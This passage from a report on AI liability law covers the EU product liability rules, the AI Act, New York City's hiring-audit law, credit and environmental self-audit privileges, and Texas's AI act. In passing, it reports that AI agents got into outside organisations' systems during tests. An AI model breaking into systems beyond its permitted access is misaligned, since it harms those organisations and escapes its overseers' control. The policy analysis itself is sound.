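Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on an Austrian law that generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This process is slow. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled in the applicant's favor.

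### A directive that presumes the defect

The EU adopted its product liability rules in 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it now covers software and AI. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise later while it controls the product, such as those caused by a missing security update.

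The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that a correction moved the date forward by one day. Older products stay under the old rules, so the new ones avoid an objection made to the AI LEAD Act, that it would punish developers for models they had already sold.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The directive then lets the claimant rely on several rebuttable presumptions.

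| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
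| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose a dosing model recommends too much of a sedative and injures a patient. If the developer withholds its test records, the court presumes that the model was defective, and the developer has to prove otherwise. If the developer delivers thousands of pages of logs, the court can order it to present them in an understandable form. If the patient's experts still cannot explain the model, the patient only needs to show that a defect was likely.

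The first presumption deals with withheld knowledge. A developer that never ran a test has no results to withhold, since the duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal. National law could narrow this gap. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) reports that Denmark's draft would let courts order defendants to create new documents by compiling information they already hold. A developer that had stored thousands of dosing results without comparing them could then have to compare them. Finland's draft would limit orders to how existing evidence is presented.

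Ignorance is a poor defense because liability is strict. The directive does excuse a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. But this defense depends on what could have been discovered, not on what the company knew, so a developer gains no protection by skipping a test that others could have run. Most of the drafts Covington examined keep this defense, but Finland's omits it.

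### Who counts as the manufacturer

A hospital that uses a model as supplied is not its manufacturer, so an injured patient would normally claim against the developer under the directive and against the hospital under other law. A company can become a manufacturer in two ways. One is by selling the product under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business offering an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for physical harm, even if another company built the technology. The other is by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. A clinic network that retrains a dosing model for children and distributes it to its clinics could therefore become liable as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect lay in a part it did not change.

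When several companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally. But the directive lets a larger manufacturer agree in advance not to seek repayment from a small software supplier whose component it uses. This encourages start-ups to sell components but gives them less reason to test them, because a claimant will usually sue the company with more money. Germany and Slovakia omitted the provision from their draft laws, according to Covington.

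### The limit: a rejected applicant has no claim

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble lists discrimination and purely financial loss among the harms that do not by themselves trigger liability. A dark-skinned patient may have a claim if a model misses their melanoma because its developer tested it mainly on light skin, but the directive gives the same person no claim if a model rejects them for a job or a flat, however opaque the model is.

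It also depends on national law, which is late in many countries. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's new law is due to cover apps, software and AI from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Claimants usually cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient may have to rely on the old law for some time.

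### The proposal that would have covered discrimination

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for harms that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allows damages. A rejected applicant could have asked a court to order the developer or deployer of a high-risk hiring system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that the breach caused the model's output.

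The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Interest revived in 2026 after AI agents got into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, names Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the existing AI Act is sufficient.

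*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger "innovative". The comparison fits AI agents that break into computers better than it fits biased scores, because a rejected applicant may never learn that anything went wrong. A new proposal aimed at such agents could easily leave out the disclosure rules that would have helped rejected applicants.

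### What the AI Act asks of each company

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is designed to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness. It does not list private tenant screening, but a screening score that assesses creditworthiness may qualify as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the developer, which the act calls the provider, to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output. The developer must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its known and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The RISE Act's model cards, by contrast, need not break results down by group. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report risks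 and keep its logs. A deployer that follows the instructions must still comply with discrimination law.

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk use, as an employer would by using a general chatbot to rank applicants. The original developer must then provide the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Developers of general models can easily avoid this duty by ruling out those uses. A deployer may also hesitate to correct a biased model itself, because a substantial change would bring it all the developer's duties. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would exempt changes made only to reduce a risk.

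Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the act divides responsibility for human oversight. Developers must help the people who supervise a system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. But these supervisors work for the deployer, and the bias also has organisational causes. An employer that gives recruiters one minute per application encourages them to accept the model's ranking, even if the developer displays a warning.

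The act does not give victims a general right to damages. Its duties could still help an injured person, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule may be presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported. Until the earlier date, an employer in the EU can buy a hiring model without the group-level results that Article 13 calls for.

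### Can a company explain what it does not know?

Developers and deployers object first to the cost. Kretschmer and colleagues warned in 2023 that collecting fresh data and retraining a model can cost a company more than it gains, even when society would benefit, and that requiring perfect data could discourage investment in AI. Lawmakers softened the data rule before they passed the act, so developers now have to make data error-free only as far as possible. Most small deployers also avoid the burden shift in *Danfoss*, because an employer with nine staff has no "relatively large number of employees" to compare.

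The objection about trade secrets is weaker since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because a judge can examine a secret without publishing it.

The problem is harder when the defendant really does not have the answer. Suppose 100 employers use bought models and have unexplained pay gaps. The cause is lawful in 60 cases and discrimination in 40, but no employer knows which group it is in. All the employers win if the workers must prove discrimination, but if the employers must disprove it, they all lose unless they investigate.

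Suppose losing a case costs an employer €90,000. An investigation has a 60% chance of saving the employer that amount, so it is worth €54,000. If the investigation costs €30,000, all 100 employers investigate, 60 clear themselves and 40 discover that they have been discriminating. If it costs €70,000, none of them investigates, and 60 innocent employers pay without anyone learning why the gaps exist.

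Shifting the burden therefore works well when an explanation exists or is easy to produce, but badly when a vendor refuses to cooperate or the model itself is hard to interpret. An employer can avoid hard-to-interpret models by buying a simpler one.

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their supplier contracts give them access to the information they may need to defend a product liability claim. This advice isn't evidence of what companies do.

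## Whether companies test less when results can be used against them

Critics of safe harbors expect companies to test less once the law protects them from claims. Supporters reply that companies exposed to claims also avoid testing, because a bad result can help a plaintiff. Both could be right, since a company may skip a test either because it gains nothing from the result or because it fears the result will be used against it. New York City's hiring law has produced some of the most direct evidence on whether this fear reduces testing.

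New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion without a yearly independent audit. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths guideline. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcement on July 5, 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

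Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant could still cite that ratio in a Title VII lawsuit. This is nearly the reverse of a safe harbor, because employers must publish possible evidence against themselves and get no protection in return.

### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

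Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. An employer that has posted no audit may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

The figure also doesn't represent the city's employers as a whole, because the sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers already known to have posted audits to the pool they sampled from, which probably raised the figure. Other researchers had collected 116 public audits by early November 2024, very few for a city with many thousands of employers.

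### Why so few audits were public

One explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a vendor's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and references 25%. If the employer changes the weights to 34%, 36% and 30%, the law no longer applies, even though the same model still scores the same people.

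Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

The other explanation is that employers fear publishing a bad ratio. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. According to *Null Compliance*, several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took the report down before the students began searching. It did not reply when the researchers asked about this, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

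Selective publication could produce this pattern even if many tools were biased. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 18 of the other 60 post their results, but only one of the 40 does, the public sees 19 reports, 18 of which show a ratio of at least 0.8. Employers' discretion could have the same effect, because an employer with a bad result can give the score less weight and declare its tool exempt. Nearly all the audited tools may also really have passed, though the researchers think this unlikely.

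| Possible reason for a missing audit | Evidence for it | What the researchers could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| The law did not cover the employer's tools | 23 of 26 employers that replied said so | Which tools those employers used |
| The employer tested and hid the result | Several auditors described such clients | How many employers did this |
| The employer avoided testing because it feared the result | Reasoning about legal risk | Whether any employer did this |

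The claim in the last row matters most in the debate over safe harbors, and it has the weakest support. An employer that pays for an audit and hides the result has still tested its tool. The New York evidence therefore supports the view that fear of lawsuits keeps results secret more than the view that it prevents testing. Local Law 144 may even have increased testing, since some of those employers would probably not have hired an auditor without it. But the researchers had no count of audits from before the law, so they could not measure a change.

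An employer with a bad result also has a financial reason to hide it. At the top rate, a single continuing violation costs $547,500 a year. If the employer sees a 1% chance of paying that, its expected fine is $5,475. It will stay silent if it thinks posting the ratio would add more than that to its expected legal costs.

### The state comptroller's review

Employers had good reason to think a fine unlikely. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the reviewers' test calls about hiring tools to the city hotline never reached DCWP. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

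The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a consultancy that sells such audits. The comparison can therefore help assess the quality of published audits and of the city's checks, but it cannot show how many other employers hid a result or never tested.

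DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It also declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives, or to study why it receives so few. Complaints will not provide much evidence, because applicants cannot complain about an audit they don't know exists.

Weak enforcement also makes it harder to tell how much the fear of lawsuits discouraged compliance. An outside observer can't distinguish an employer that ignored the law because it expected no fine from one that ignored it because it worried about a Title VII claim.

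### What auditors reported about vendors

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Local Law 144 puts the duty to audit only on employers, but auditors often need data that vendors hold. One auditor said getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to complying with the law. Others said nondisclosure agreements between vendors and their customers had blocked access to data. Vendors worried about revealing proprietary systems and sensitive information, so fear of liability was not the only reason they resisted.

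Some employers also had little data to give the auditors. One auditor described clients who did not record ethnicity or gender and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Another client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

The law did not require testing upstream, but five of the first 19 audit reports that the researchers found came from vendors. Vendors may have commissioned them to attract employers that needed an audit, as the earlier illustration predicts when deployers are liable and the developer is not. Five reports are too few to show how common this is.

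Interviews with auditors are a poor way to find companies that avoid testing, since those companies never hire an auditor. The auditors interviewed also earn money from audits and have an interest in stricter rules. Their accounts of clients who hid results are still useful because they are first-hand.

### How a test can help the plaintiff

Companies have a sound legal reason to fear testing. A plaintiff who reaches discovery can demand documents relevant to the claim, and a company's bias audit is plainly relevant to a claim of bias. The audit may contain the ratio that the plaintiff would otherwise have to pay an expert to calculate. It may also show when the company learned of the problem, which matters under laws that require intent. Under laws that divide damages by fault, a company that knew about a disparity and did nothing may have to pay a larger share.

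Lawyers try to reduce this risk through *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client about legal advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits, so that the employers can fix any gaps before a regulator finds them.

Privilege generally protects a lawyer's advice but not the underlying facts. Suppose an employer's lawyer hires a statistician, who finds that one group's selection rate is 0.6 times another's. A rejected applicant may never see the statistician's memo, but can demand the hiring records and have another expert calculate the same ratio. Privilege therefore hides what the employer knew more than it hides the disparity.

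This could encourage some companies to test a model they would otherwise have left unexamined, and to fix it quietly. But neither the vendor's other customers nor applicants would learn anything from the test. An employer that wants credit for its testing under California's regulations would normally have to reveal the results and give up the privilege.

### The self-test privilege in credit law

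Regulation B gives lenders a privilege specifically for voluntary *self-tests*. Neither an agency nor an applicant can obtain the results to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only if it identifies the likely cause, corrects it and compensates any applicant the test identified as a victim. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its own defense.

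The duty to correct problems is a strength, but the privilege does not cover the most useful test of a lending model, a statistical analysis of existing loan files. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15* excludes this analysis because a self-test must produce information that the lender could not get from its loan files. It gives the use of fictitious applicants as an example of a test that qualifies.

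Suppose a lender tests a model it bought in two ways. It submits 500 pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the model treats every pair alike because it does not use names as an input. The lender then analyzes its real applications and finds that the model approved 65% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The privilege could cover the paired test but not the analysis that found the disparity.

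A lender might try to avoid this problem by inventing a large pool of applicants from public data and comparing approval rates within it. The CFPB's commentary leaves room for new testing methods but does not mention this one. A court could decide that the lender might have learned the same thing from its own files.

The 2026 change to Regulation B also makes it less certain that the self-test privilege protects tests for unintended effects. According to the CFPB, the privilege covers only tests that a lender designs specifically to check its compliance with ECOA or Regulation B. But the bureau now says that ECOA does not cover unintended effects, so a plaintiff could argue that a test for them does not qualify. The privilege also does not apply to a lawsuit filed only under a state's fair-lending law, which is the main route left for claims about unintended effects in car loans and credit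 cards.

Mandatory tests do not qualify for the privilege either. If a state required lenders to audit their models, the privilege would not cover the results, even though the requirement would produce more tests.

### What happened when polluters audited themselves

Environmental regulators began rewarding self-audits long before anyone proposed safe harbors for AI. In 1995, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy that reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily discover their own violations, disclose them promptly, correct them and prevent them from recurring. According to a research summary on the EPA's website, studies of the policy suggest that it does not improve compliance.

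Some states offered companies more by making audit reports privileged, granting immunity from penalties, or both. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that these laws did not affect whether companies audited themselves or disclosed violations, according to Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which opposed such laws, but the agency did not conduct the survey.

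Economists who compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 reached a more favorable conclusion. They found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections, while sweeping immunity raised both. They attributed the reductions to more self-auditing, although the outcomes they studied were pollution and inspections, not the number of audits.

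The difference between limited and sweeping immunity fits the earlier illustration, in which a company fixes its model only if its protection depends on doing so. It also suggests that legal protection doesn't always reduce care. But the evidence from environmental law is mixed, and researchers disagree even about whether more inspections lead companies to disclose more violations.

Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that deployers may have less to gain than polluters from reporting their own violations. Inspectors can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney or pipes, so a polluter that hides its audit still risks being caught. But a regulator usually needs the employer's or developer's records to measure a hiring model's effects.

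A state privilege may also fail in federal court. In a 2021 case about alleged Clean Air Act violations, the defendants tried to withhold emissions test reports under a Texas law that makes environmental audits privileged. *Scope of privilege for environmental compliance audits*, a note by the law firm Adams and Reese, reports that the court refused to apply the state privilege. A state privilege for AI audits would probably run into the same trouble in a federal discrimination suit.

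### Texas protects companies that discover their own violations

Texas's 2025 AI law, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, includes a protection for testing. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to cure the violation. State agencies can add sanctions against businesses they license.

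A court may not hold a company liable if the company discovered the violation in any of four ways:

- Feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred.
- Testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave.
- Following guidelines from state agencies.
- An internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

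Colorado's 2024 act had a similar defense but also required the company to cure the violation. The Texas defense does not, so read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation in March and was still ignoring it in December. A company could argue for that reading, though a court might reject it, and the attorney general's notice would give the company another reason to act.

The Texas defense can apply when a company discovers its own intent by testing. This makes more sense for a large organisation, where a test might reveal that one employee had built a discriminatory rule into a model. A test could therefore serve as a defense in Texas even though it might count as evidence of intent under ECOA.

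The defense still gives companies little reason to start testing. A model with a ratio of 0.6 does not violate the act unless someone intended to discriminate, so a company that never tests is already fairly safe and is unlikely to spend $40,000 on an audit for protection it does not need. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it tested.

The protection also applies only when the attorney general sues under the act. It would not stop a rejected applicant from using the same test results in a federal lawsuit, which is the larger risk. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can ask a company for its performance metrics and any known limitations of its system, and a company that has never tested has less to hand over.

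Vendors get a separate defense if "another person" uses their system in a way the act prohibits. They do not have to show that they tested the system or warned the customer.

### Protecting auditors without excusing developers

Some proposals would protect the people who run tests instead of the company whose model they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for audits of the most capable general-purpose models. It addresses safety and security risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks, rather than discrimination in hiring or housing.

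An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer it examines, and it might turn down the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit, for instance from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. A developer can also suspend independent researchers' accounts for breaking its terms of service during a test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a safe harbor that covers both lawsuits and suspensions. To qualify, testers would have to follow disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information.

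The proposal rules out a "liability gap" in which neither developer nor auditor is liable for harm within the scope of an audit. Brundage and colleagues are wary of liability shields for developers, and warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make things worse. They think the case for a shield is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model and the developer could not have prevented it even by following best practice.

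Such a rule avoids the main objection to vendor-reliance defenses, since developers remain liable for the harm their models cause. It could also help expose discrimination if lawmakers extended it to screening tools. Without it, a researcher might hesitate to submit invented applications, like those in the earlier tenant-screening example, if the vendor's terms banned them. Developers can also act without a statute by promising in writing not to sue or suspend good-faith testers.

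However, the safe harbor does not give a company a reason to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues look to insurers, customers and governments that could demand audits before buying to provide that reason.

### Measuring outcomes is not the same as explaining them

None of this evidence shows whether liability makes models easier to interpret. The New York researchers looked at published ratios and notices, and the environmental studies concerned pollution and compliance. Any effect on interpretability has to be inferred from what each rule rewards.

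Employers can comply with Local Law 144 by counting outcomes, without anyone having to explain the model. The law might push a few employers towards simpler tools, because it does not cover systems whose weights a person sets by hand, as *Auditing Work* points out. An employer could avoid the audit by replacing a vendor's machine-learning model with a hand-weighted scorecard that anyone can read. The scorecard could still discriminate, and the law would not require anyone to check it.

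The credit privilege favors tests that explain decisions over tests that measure disparities. A lender that submits altered applications to find out which input reverses a decision may be able to keep the results privileged if it designed the test to check compliance with ECOA. Texas's defense favors neither kind of test, since a company can qualify by testing a model's outputs without learning why the model produced them.

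A safe harbor for auditors removes a legal risk but does not give them access to the model. Researchers can test outcomes from outside, but they may need the model's weights and internal activity to study how it reaches its answers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received access to the internals of frontier models.

Researchers could test whether legal duties influence how interpretable developers make their models by studying vendors that sell to both American lenders, who must explain refusals, and employers, who generally don't have to. If the duties have an influence, the same vendor's credit models should be easier to explain than its hiring models.
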